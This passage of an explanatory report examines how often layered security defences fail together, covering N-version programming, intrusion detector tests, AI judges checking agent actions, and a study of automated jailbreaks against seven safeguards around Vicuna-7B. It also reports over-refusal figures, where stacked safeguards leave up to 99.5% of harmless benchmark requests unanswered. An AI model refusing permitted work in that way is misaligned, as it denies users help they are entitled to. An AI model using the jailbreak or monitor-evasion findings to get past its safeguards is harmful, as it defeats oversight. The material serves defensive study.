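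In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the tests.

The programs Knight and Leveson tested failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. By their statistics, independent failures would have led two or more programs to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

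The shared faults turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher or textbook does not seem to explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They also suggested that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, which would support Littlewood's doubt about a constant β.

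The experiment was limited because it used only one problem, most of the programmers had little work experience, and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Diversity*, a history of this research, reports that groups of three voting programs were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

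*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of five agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

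Voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The gain came from outvoting the occasional bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed 419. But voting did little about shared mistakes. In each of the three languages, exactly 419 tests were failed by two or more programs. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometrical calculation, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most programs in a group share.

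Layers from different sources share somewhat fewer failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems and then simulated votes among three or five solutions. The votes achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model.

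### Whether probability applies to deliberate attacks

These models come from the study of accidents. Security specialists often object that attacks are deliberate, so there seems to be no random event whose probability could be calculated.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies to deliberate attacks as well as accidental failures, because it describes what the defender can know rather than how a failure happens. Engineers once objected to assigning probabilities to software failures, since a bug produces the same failure every time the same conditions occur. But nobody knows when those conditions will next occur, so the owner is still uncertain. In the same way, the owner of a network does not know who will attack next, with what method, or whether it will work. The attacker is uncertain too, because he does not fully know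 the system. A probability here expresses how strongly someone should believe that an event will happen, so the event need not repeat under identical conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that an attacker's intention makes some difference. Once an attacker finds a hole, others may use it intensively until someone repairs it, so they suggest measuring the time to the first successful break-in separately. They also accept that the numbers are hard to get. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on one-off attacks by a hostile government.

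For that reason they value probability mostly for comparing designs and for exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism. This limit seems sensible, because a company that cannot estimate its yearly risk of a break-in may still be able to show that one pair of layers works better than another over a wide range of assumptions.

### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to stop layers from failing together, which they call *separation*, *forced diversity* and *tailored diversity*.

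Separating two layers means keeping them away from shared causes of failure, for example by running them on different machines with different power supplies. At best, this normally makes their failures independent, and it usually falls short of that because both layers still face the same attacks.

How much separation helps depends on the threat. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses has thirteen root name servers at the top, and any one of them can do the job. They are far apart, so a fire at one leaves the others running. If each server has its own strong password, breaking into all thirteen takes about thirteen times the work. But distance doesn't help if they all run software with the same hidden flaw, because an attacker who can enter one can enter the rest with little extra effort.

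Extra copies can even create a new risk. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (2016), Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini studied a motor controller that receives each sensor reading over three encrypted channels and acts on the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a reading but only one to spy on the readings, so every added channel gives a spy another chance.

Forced diversity means making the layers in different ways, for instance by requiring two teams to use different algorithms. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. In the original model, all programmers find the same inputs hard. With different methods, an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other, so their programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures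 were independent.

The theory does not guarantee an improvement for any particular system. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues simulated attacks on networks that ran a mixture of software in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021). The mixture did not always make the whole network more secure, because the result depended heavily on how many flaws the alternative programs had. Assuming that those flaws were independent also overstated the effort an attacker would need.

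In tailored diversity, the designer goes further and picks each new layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This is seldom possible for software bugs, which are unknown in advance, but people often know which classes of attack a security measure handles badly. A phone code, for example, does nothing to stop a malicious attachment.

### Why a tailored layer can do better than independence

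Littlewood and Strigini express all this in a formula for two intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. Let Q_A and Q_B be the detectors' overall miss rates. Then

joint miss rate = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive when detectors A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero when their misses are unrelated, and negative when B tends to catch the attacks A misses. If the detectors have identical weaknesses, the covariance equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance.

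In the earlier example, layers A and B each missed 2% of easy attacks and 38% of hard ones. A third layer, C, might instead miss 38% of the attacks that are easy for A and 2% of those that are hard for A. On an even mix of the two kinds, all three layers miss 20% of attacks, so their overall miss rates don't show this difference.

| Pair | Attacks easy for A | Attacks hard for A | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
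| A and B | 0.04% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| A and C | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

If the layers failed independently, they would both fail together 4% of the time. The pair with opposite weaknesses does so less than a fifth as often, and the pair with the same weakness nearly twice as often.

Attackers also choose the mix of attacks. If they learn that the hard class works and drop the easy one, the joint miss rate of A and B doubles to 14.4%, while that of A and C stays at 0.76%. To raise the miss rate of A and C, they would have to find a new class of attack that both layers handle badly.

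Nobody can measure a detector's miss rate for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest sorting attacks into types and measuring each layer on each type. If at least one of the two layers is equally likely to miss every attack of a given type, the designer can multiply the layers' miss rates for that type and average the products over the types. Network load and similar conditions can define further types, because they may affect both detectors at once.

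Even if that assumption is doubtful, the pair cannot miss more of any type than the better of its two layers misses alone. This gives a cautious upper limit of 2% for A and C, which is still lower than independence would predict. For A and B the limit is 20%, which does not guarantee any improvement over a single layer.

The two best detectors need not be the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of detectors often gave only an average over all attacks, which is useless for choosing a second detector to go with the first. Choosing a combination of antivirus products or AI safeguards also requires results for each type of attack.

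### Many attempts

Most attackers can try more than once, so a small joint miss rate may not be small enough. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses a simple formula for this:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each of n layers misses an attack with probability p, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

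If each layer misses 10% of attacks and attackers make 1,000 attempts, three layers leave a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and six layers leave a 0.1% chance. Each added layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts, and Lohn concludes that a few more layers could offset enormous growth in the number of attacks.

The calculation assumes independence between layers and between attempts. Lohn relaxed the assumption about layers in a 2019 paper, *Defense in Depth*. He multiplied the chance of getting past each layer after the first by a dependence factor. A factor of 2 means that these layers miss 20% of the attacks that reach them instead of 10%. The beta factor instead represents a shared cause that defeats all the layers at once. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 attempts, with β at only 0.001.

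| Layers | Independent | Dependence factor of 2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 98% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.005% | 10% |

Under the dependence factor, extra layers still help, but less. With a shared cause, they stop helping at about 10%, however many the defender adds. The shared cause here accounts for only one in a thousand of each layer's misses, which would be very hard to notice in a test. A defender who relies on many layers therefore needs to look for anything that could defeat them all, such as a shared administrator account or a login relay that gets past every kind of phone code.

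Similar attempts, however, help the defender. Lohn notes that today's large automated attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because they repeat one technique. A thousand identical attempts are therefore about as likely to get through as one, which three independent layers stop 99.9% of the time. He worries that AI could make each attempt different, which would bring back the 63% chance that at least one of the thousand gets through.

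Layers give even less protection against an attacker who can tell which layer stopped him, keeps trying until he beats it, and can then beat it every time. He doesn't need to get past every layer by luck in a single attempt. Lohn estimates that he needs n(1 − p)/p attempts to beat n layers that each miss a fraction p of attacks. For six layers that each miss 10%, that is about 54 attempts, compared with an average of about a million without learning. Each extra layer adds only nine attempts instead of multiplying the number by ten.

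Repeated attempts can still give an attacker away. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers who learn, 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million. The calculation assumes that the defender throws out every attacker he detects and repairs all the layers that attacker had broken. If nobody acts on the alarms, each attacker gets through all 15 layers after about 285 attempts.

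## How far real security layers overlap

Companies can rarely measure overlap from their own records. When an early layer blocks an attack, as in the Dridex campaign, nobody learns how later layers would have handled it. Security products also keep no log of the attacks they miss, as Walder and Morales note in *Cyber Resilience*, a brief for the product-testing firm NSS Labs. A few research teams have instead tested several layers against the same attacks in the laboratory. In most of their results, layers that work in similar ways overlap far more than layers that work differently.

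### Products that do the same job

NSS Labs tested 37 security products from 24 companies in 2012 and early 2013, and Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, calculated how well they would have worked in pairs. Thirteen were antivirus products for individual computers. The rest were either intrusion prevention systems, which are network devices that scan traffic for known attacks and block them, or newer firewalls that do similar scanning. Engineers launched working exploits through each product and recorded which ones got past. They used up to 1,711 exploits on the network devices and 43 recent ones on the antivirus products. The industry already knew about all of the exploits.

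The table compares the joint miss rate that multiplication predicts with the one that Frei measured, averaged over all pairs of each type.

| Pair | Average miss rate alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antivirus products | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| Two intrusion prevention systems (2012) | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Two firewalls (2013) | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
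| Intrusion prevention system and firewall (2012) | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% |

Multiplying two products' miss rates underestimated the share of exploits that both missed for 554 of the 606 pairs, and for 58 pairs the estimate was more than ten times too low. The 2013 firewalls missed 4% of exploits on average, but a second firewall missed about 22% of those that got past the first. Combining an intrusion prevention system with a firewall did not clearly help, probably because both look for signs of known attacks in the same traffic.

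In a 2013 test of nine firewalls, combining more of them would have helped less and less. Eight exploits got past all nine. If the firewalls had failed independently, the chance of even one exploit doing so would have been less than one in a billion. An average pair let through about 15 exploits, so adding the other seven firewalls would have stopped only about seven more exploits.

Pairs of products still did much better than single products. A second antivirus product cut misses by about 43%, and a second network device of the same type cut them by roughly 80 to 90%. When NSS Labs announced the results, Frei stressed that only 3% of pairs had stopped every exploit. Stopping every one of more than a thousand exploits is a strict standard, and the 3% figure doesn't show how much most pairs improved on one product.

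Frei attributes the overlap to most security companies using the same sources of threat intelligence and vulnerability research, which leaves their products with the same gaps. The research firm Securosis accepted this explanation and called the problem groupthink. But Frei gives no data on which companies used which sources, and the same pattern would appear if some exploits were harder for any product to recognise.

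Securosis also complained that the brief does not show how much protection each layer adds when a company starts with a firewall, then installs an intrusion prevention system, then protects individual computers. Frei could not calculate the effect of the last step because the antivirus and network tests had too few exploits in common.

The figures also give every exploit equal weight, whether criminals use it daily or hardly ever. This matters because coverage can differ sharply between targets. Walder and Morales report that antivirus products in an NSS test stopped nearly all attacks on one release of Java but fewer than 5% of attacks on a later release. A company that updated Java could therefore lose most of its antivirus protection against attacks on it.

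### Layers that examine different evidence

Research on antivirus engines is consistent with the NSS results. Bishop, Gashi and colleagues ran different engines on the same malware to measure the gain from combining them. Boggs, Du and Stolfo note in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* that such studies have all found a benefit, but that they cover only one kind of layer.

To compare layers that inspect different parts of an attack, Boggs and colleagues chose the drive-by download, in which a web page installs malware on a visitor's computer through a flaw in the browser or one of its add-ons. When the attack arrives by email, a spam filter can inspect the message, a reputation service can check the web address against a list of suspect sites, an intrusion detector can watch the network traffic, and an antivirus product can scan the downloaded file. Product tests usually give each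 type of defence its own samples, so they cannot show whether a spam filter and an antivirus product miss the same attacks.

The researchers therefore collected and linked every part of each attack. They took links from a feed of about a million spam emails a day and opened them on virtual machines with vulnerable browsers and add-ons. If a new program file appeared on a machine, they counted the machine as infected and stored the file with the email, the addresses visited and the recorded traffic. In five and a half weeks they recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails. Many of the emails were slight variations of one another, so the researchers grouped them into 36 campaigns.

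They then tested more than 40 products, most of them antivirus engines. A product got credit for a campaign only if it detected every attack in it, because an attacker can easily send another variant and needs only one to succeed.

The best antivirus product caught 29 of the 36 campaigns and the best reputation service caught 22. Together they caught 33 and missed 3. If the two had been independent, they would have missed 2.7 on average. The reputation service caught four of the seven campaigns that the antivirus product missed (57%), close to the 61% it caught overall.

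Boggs and colleagues then looked for a layer that would catch the remaining three campaigns.

| Possible third layer | Campaigns caught alone | Caught of the remaining three |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (SpamAssassin) | 31 | 3 |
| Intrusion detector (Snort) | 27 | 2 |
| Users who did not click | 23 | 1 |

For the last row, the researchers sent one email from each campaign to ten people, after replacing the malicious link with a harmless one. Seventeen of the 360 people clicked. The 23 campaigns are those in which nobody clicked, so that number would be lower with more recipients.

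Over all pairs of products, detections overlapped slightly more than they would have by chance, though some pairs overlapped less. Even a slight correlation matters when few attacks get through. Boggs and colleagues give the example of two products that catch 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. The pair would catch 95.6% of attacks, whereas they expect slightly less than the 98% it would catch if the products were independent. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 plus a covariance of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.4%, more than double the 2% for independent products.

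Boggs and colleagues suggest that the low overlap may come from a lack of information sharing between security companies, which is almost the opposite of Frei's explanation for high overlap. Both could be right. Boggs and colleagues tested products within minutes or hours of each attack, when a company's own luck and methods probably matter most. Many of the exploits Frei tested were several years old, so the companies had time to learn from one another, and the exploits their products still missed may have been those missing from the sources they shared.

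In the drive-by study, the average product caught 11.3 of the 36 campaigns on first scan and 27.3 after weeks of rescanning. When a product eventually caught a campaign it had first missed, it took 5.7 days on average. A test on malware collected the month before would therefore have made most of these products look much better than they were on the day of the attack.

The near-independence of the best pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 36 campaigns and the researchers picked the best two products after seeing the results. The attacks also came from mass spam, which spam filters are designed to catch. Boggs and colleagues expected spam filters and reputation services to start failing against attackers who write a message for one target and use a fresh web address. Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics* page dates the data to spring 2012 and warns that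 they are unsuitable for testing current products.

### A list of rules and a panel of AI judges

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands or changing files, so developers often check each action before it happens. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two kinds of check on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The experiment includes both similar and dissimilar layers, which allows a direct comparison.

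The first kind of layer was a set of 174 rules that each check the action's text for a pattern. The second was an AI judge, a chat model that labels the action "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Yang used four judges, three of them Claude models from Anthropic and the fourth OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
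| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Each of the two judges missed 59 harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about 6 misses in common, but they had 29. The second judge therefore missed about half of the actions the first judge missed, compared with a tenth of all harmful actions.

Yang expresses this as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, meaning the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of attacks. One layer that misses 10.5% of actions lets through 10.5%, and two independent ones let through 1.1%. The two judges let through 5.2%, so they were worth something between one layer and two. The number n solves 0.105ⁿ = 0.052, which gives

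n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

When two layers have different miss rates, Yang uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For the rules and the judge, this is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 11.9%, so the pair is equivalent to ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.05, independent layers. The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent layer, and the rules added a whole one. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true value for that pair could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.5.

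The lowest possible score is 1, the value of a single layer, only if the two layers have equal miss rates. If the rates differ, the layers score above 1 even when their weaknesses overlap as much as possible. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with the judges, the list could not have scored below 1.83, so its scores of about 1.9 do not show that it was independent of them.

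Any two judges together were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules with any one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. In a separate run, GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were together worth 1.26 layers.

These results depend partly on how to count the answer "review", which refers the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 gave that answer for 47 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it does not. Yang calculated everything both ways and found that the choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most decisions. The contrast between the rules and the judges held both ways.

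Yang developed the rules, and Yang's project team wrote most of the test actions, which may have made the rules look good. The rules did much worse on a set about cloud services and software supply chains, which they were not written for, missing 52.9% of its harmful actions. A layer can stop too little to be useful even if it is independent of the others. With "review" counted as a miss, the rules plus one judge did better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on the largest set, but in only 1 of 12 on the cloud set.

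Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky commands collected by a different team, and every layer missed most of them. The rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 (identical failures) to 1 (independence), and two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. As before, the rules and a judge were closer to independence than two judges, but only about halfway to it. Yang's formal test could not establish independence on the original actions either, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that any correlation in those actions was too small to detect.

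No attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only the judge would be left to stop it. Yang therefore warns developers not to treat a value near two as protection against an attack that targets what both layers miss.

### Solo miss rates and added protection

Vendors and researchers usually report how well a layer works alone. Yang checked whether this figure predicts how much the layer adds to others. The four judges can form four teams of three. For each team, Yang counted the harmful actions that the team missed and a new layer caught, then added the four counts, so an action can count more than once. In these figures, "review" counts as a miss.

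| Added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Newly caught, total for four teams |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| The list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and a fourth judge looked almost equally good on their own, but the rules added about four times as much. When "review" was counted as a stop, the gap narrowed to 31 versus 21.

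The extra rule pack cut the rules' own miss rate by 20% and stopped 15 more harmful actions in the cloud set, but all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. A developer who looked only at the rules' miss rate would have seen a clear improvement, even though the change did nothing for the whole system. This one example does not show that extra rules are usually wasted, but it does show that a better score for the rules alone does not guarantee extra protection.

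The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions but still improved the combined defence. It added much less than the full set of rules, though, so a layer's poor score in isolation is not evidence that it will be valuable in combination. What a layer adds depends on both how it works and how well it does its job.

The miss rates of individual layers were not stable in Yang's experiment. One of the Claude judges missed 95 harmful actions in the main run. An older version, which Yang tested later under somewhat different conditions, missed only 21 but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 in the main run. The overlap hardly changed, as the rules were still close to independent of the judges and the judges still missed many of the same actions. The pattern of overlap may therefore be a better guide to choosing layers than any single miss rate.

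Frei found a similar gap between how network devices performed alone and together. Two devices with the same miss rate could perform very differently depending on which devices they were combined with, and some pairs were hardly better than a single device. He advises companies to choose combinations based on which exploits each product blocks.

### Overlap that comes from difficult cases

Layers overlap partly because some attacks are hard for all of them, as the theory of correlated failure predicts. Yang estimated that this explained 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how "review" was counted, and concluded that the share cannot be determined from the data.

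Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, approached the same problem by running attacks with no defence at all. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They put seven safeguards around it:

- a filter for improbable text
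- a statistical check for unusual text
- two probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity
- a guard model, which is a separate AI trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

An automated attacker took 100 harmful requests and searched for a prompt that would get each one past each safeguard, knowing which safeguard it faced. The researchers then compared which requests succeeded against each safeguard. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between any two safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that the same requests succeeded against both. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

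However, two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model gave lists with an average correlation of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so the lists correlated mainly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by only 0.026, while the three measurements of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

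Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the experiment cannot show that the safeguards caused the overlap, but they do not conclude that the safeguards were independent. A repeat on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, was inconclusive because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests and the baseline varied too much between runs.

They also tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes gave identical results because neither blocked anything. Two layers that block nothing have a correlation of 1, so the researchers recommend including the unprotected model in any such test. The filter did block every prompt from an older kind of attack that leaves strange-looking text, but none from an attacker that wrote fluent sentences.

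### One strong layer and six weak ones

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 3% of the time against the guard model alone. The voting method reduced the success rate to 65%, and the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, within the margin of error of the unprotected rate.

With all seven safeguards in place, the attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 of 300 (3%) for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A second attack method, which had an AI model rewrite its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort, so a developer could not safely assume that the success rate would stay at 3%.

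Combining safeguards helped more when the researchers removed the guard model. The remaining six together let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. But the researchers had predicted 47%, by counting only the requests that had succeeded against every safeguard separately. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse than predicted, and none of the four did better than its stronger member alone.

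Some of this shortfall probably comes from chance variation between the separate attacks. Based on the figures for the unprotected model, two runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests, even though each succeeds on 74%. Counting only the requests that succeed both times would therefore make two useless safeguards look useful. Three of the four pairs had predicted rates of 65% to 67% and measured rates of 72% to 76%, which is about what this effect would produce. Attacking the whole stack is thus a better test than combining the results of separate attacks.

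More layers also mean more chances to block something harmless. Boggs and colleagues left false alarms for later work, so their study shows only the gains from combining layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false alarms with 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones and 400 more from a benchmark for excessive refusals. The table gives the share of each set that went unanswered.

| | 100 matched requests | 400 benchmark requests |
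|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Requests refused by at least one safeguard tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| All seven together, if they refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven together, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless requests when tested alone, so the full stack should have refused only 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The added instruction and the voting method change what the model receives or produces, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

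Adding the six other safeguards to the guard model would have prevented two more successful attacks in 300 and left 57 more harmless requests in every 100 unanswered. The number left unanswered depends on the safeguards' settings. The researchers had set the filter, the statistical check and the probes to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. Even so, with one of the probes, 26% of the matched harmless requests went unanswered, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. The false-alarm rate on one kind of request can therefore be much lower than the rate on another.

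## Mitigations that block an attack and mitigations that only slow it

The coverage figures from Frei's and Yang's tests show how many attacks were stopped or missed, but not how hard the attacker worked or whether a stopped attacker would have got through with another week or a cheaper tool. This matters a great deal for memory-corruption attacks, which make a program overwrite parts of its own memory. Software makers have been adding layers of defence against them since the late 1990s, and in 2026 several teams measured how well those layers hold up against AI models that can write exploits.

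### How a buffer overflow becomes a takeover

A program often has to store input whose length it cannot know in advance, such as a name typed into a form. It copies the input into a *buffer*, a fixed amount of memory reserved for it. If the buffer holds 100 characters, the programmer forgot to limit the length, and someone sends 150, the last 50 overwrite the memory after the buffer. This is a *buffer overflow*. It can happen in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, because they leave length checks to the programmer.

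The memory after the buffer may hold something important. When one routine in a program calls another, the program stores a *return address*, which records where to carry on afterwards. Return addresses sit in an area of memory called the *stack*, which also holds many buffers, so an overflow can overwrite a return address. An attacker who chooses the input can then influence what the program does next, and in the worst case can make it run instructions of his choice. This is *arbitrary code execution*, and it lets him do anything the program can do. If the program is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, he controls the whole machine.

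Overflows are one kind of memory-safety flaw. A program can also read past the end of a buffer and expose private data, or keep using memory after releasing it.

### What each mitigation denies the attacker

To do real harm with the overflow, the attacker has to change memory without the program detecting it, know where to redirect the program, have something harmful for it to run, and end up with enough privileges to make the attack worthwhile. Each of the usual mitigations prevents one of these.

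| Mitigation | What it denies the attacker | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Replacing a return address unnoticed | A random value that he does not know |
| Non-executable memory | Running the data he sent as code | A rule that the processor enforces |
| Address randomisation | Knowing where code and data are | Addresses that stay secret |
| Sandbox | Using the rest of the system after a takeover | A boundary without holes |
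| Memory tagging | Reaching memory outside the intended block | Labels that the processor compares |

A *stack canary* is a random value placed between a routine's buffers and its return address. An overflow that runs on to the return address changes the canary first. The program checks the canary before using the return address and shuts down if the value is wrong. The attack then causes a crash, which can still hurt a server's users but does less harm than a takeover. Canaries protect only the routines that have them, and they do nothing about overflows in other parts of memory.

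*Non-executable memory* blocks the simplest form of the attack, in which the input contains the instructions that the attacker wants to run. The processor will not run anything from memory that the program can write to, a rule also written as W^X, for "write or execute, but not both". Input always lands in writable memory, so it cannot run as code. The attacker can still use the overflow to damage the program's data.

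With *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR), the operating system puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places each time the program starts. KASLR does the same for the kernel each time the machine starts. An attacker who can replace an address still needs a correct one to put there, and a wrong one usually crashes the program.

A *sandbox* limits what a program may do, on the assumption that an attacker will take it over. The part of a browser that displays a web page has no permission to open the user's files. Like the limits on the clerk's account, a sandbox doesn't prevent break-ins but makes them less harmful. Chrome has a second, inner sandbox in V8, the component that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), it walls off the memory that holds a page's JavaScript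 objects, so that a flaw in V8 does not let the attacker get deeper into the browser.

*Memory tagging* is the newest of the five. In Arm's version, the processor gives every 16-byte block of memory one of 16 labels and stores the same label in each address that points to the block. When the program uses an address, the processor compares the two labels and reports an error if they differ. This catches the overflow itself, a step earlier than the other mitigations. If the labels are random, a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so tagging catches about 94% of stray accesses. The software can also give neighbouring blocks different labels, so that an overflow into the next block always fails. Apple now builds a form of tagging into its phones.

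These five layers work in quite different ways, as the rules and the AI judge did in Yang's experiment, and several of them hinder the same attack, so combining them looks promising. They are not fully independent, though. Canaries and address randomisation both depend on the attacker being unable to read the program's memory, so a single flaw that discloses memory may weaken both.

### Work factor, friction and hard barriers

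A *hard barrier* is a mitigation that denies the attacker something the attack needs. *Friction* is protection that comes from making an attack slow, tedious or expensive, but not impossible.

The idea of measuring security by the attacker's effort goes back at least to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They borrowed the term *work factor* from physical security, where a safe's rating depends on how long a burglar needs to open it. They proposed comparing the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

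Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the principle doesn't fit every mechanism. Some protections can't be defeated by systematic attack, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation. They thought it very hard to estimate how long such a search would take. These protections are close to the modern idea of a hard barrier, which is also vulnerable to implementation mistakes.

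The difference shows up in the attacker's accounts. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it works and G what success is worth to him. An attacker who wants money goes ahead if

c / p < G

Suppose a working exploit is worth $20,000 to a criminal, an attempt takes $5,000 of an expert's time, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success costs him $50,000 on average, so he leaves the target alone. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, each success costs $500. The mitigation still stops nine attempts in ten, so a laboratory test would show the same 90% coverage as before, but it no longer deters him. Cheaper attempts don't help him against a hard barrier, because his chance of success is zero until he obtains whatever he is missing.

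### The claim that AI weakens friction

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws and writing exploits. Based on tests of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) argues that mitigations that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" may become much weaker against attackers who use AI, because language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. The paper says hard barriers remain important and gives KASLR and W^X as examples.

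The first half of the claim is plausible. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. A thousand runs looking for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a serious 27-year-old flaw. But Carlini and colleagues give no example of a mitigation that works by friction and do not compare systems with and without one, so this half of the claim rests on a reasonable inference about tedious work.

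Their Linux results are the best evidence for the second half. The model found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the intended memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them over a network. After several thousand scans of the code it had not managed to exploit any of these flaws, which Carlini and colleagues put down to the kernel's defence in depth. (It did exploit a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, over the network, but there the usual mitigations happened not to apply.)

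The model did succeed with *local privilege escalation*, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it. One flaw was rarely enough, because with all the defences on, each typically allows one forbidden action, such as reading or writing kernel memory, and neither is much use alone. In nearly a dozen cases the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working exploit.

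### Whether address randomisation is a hard barrier

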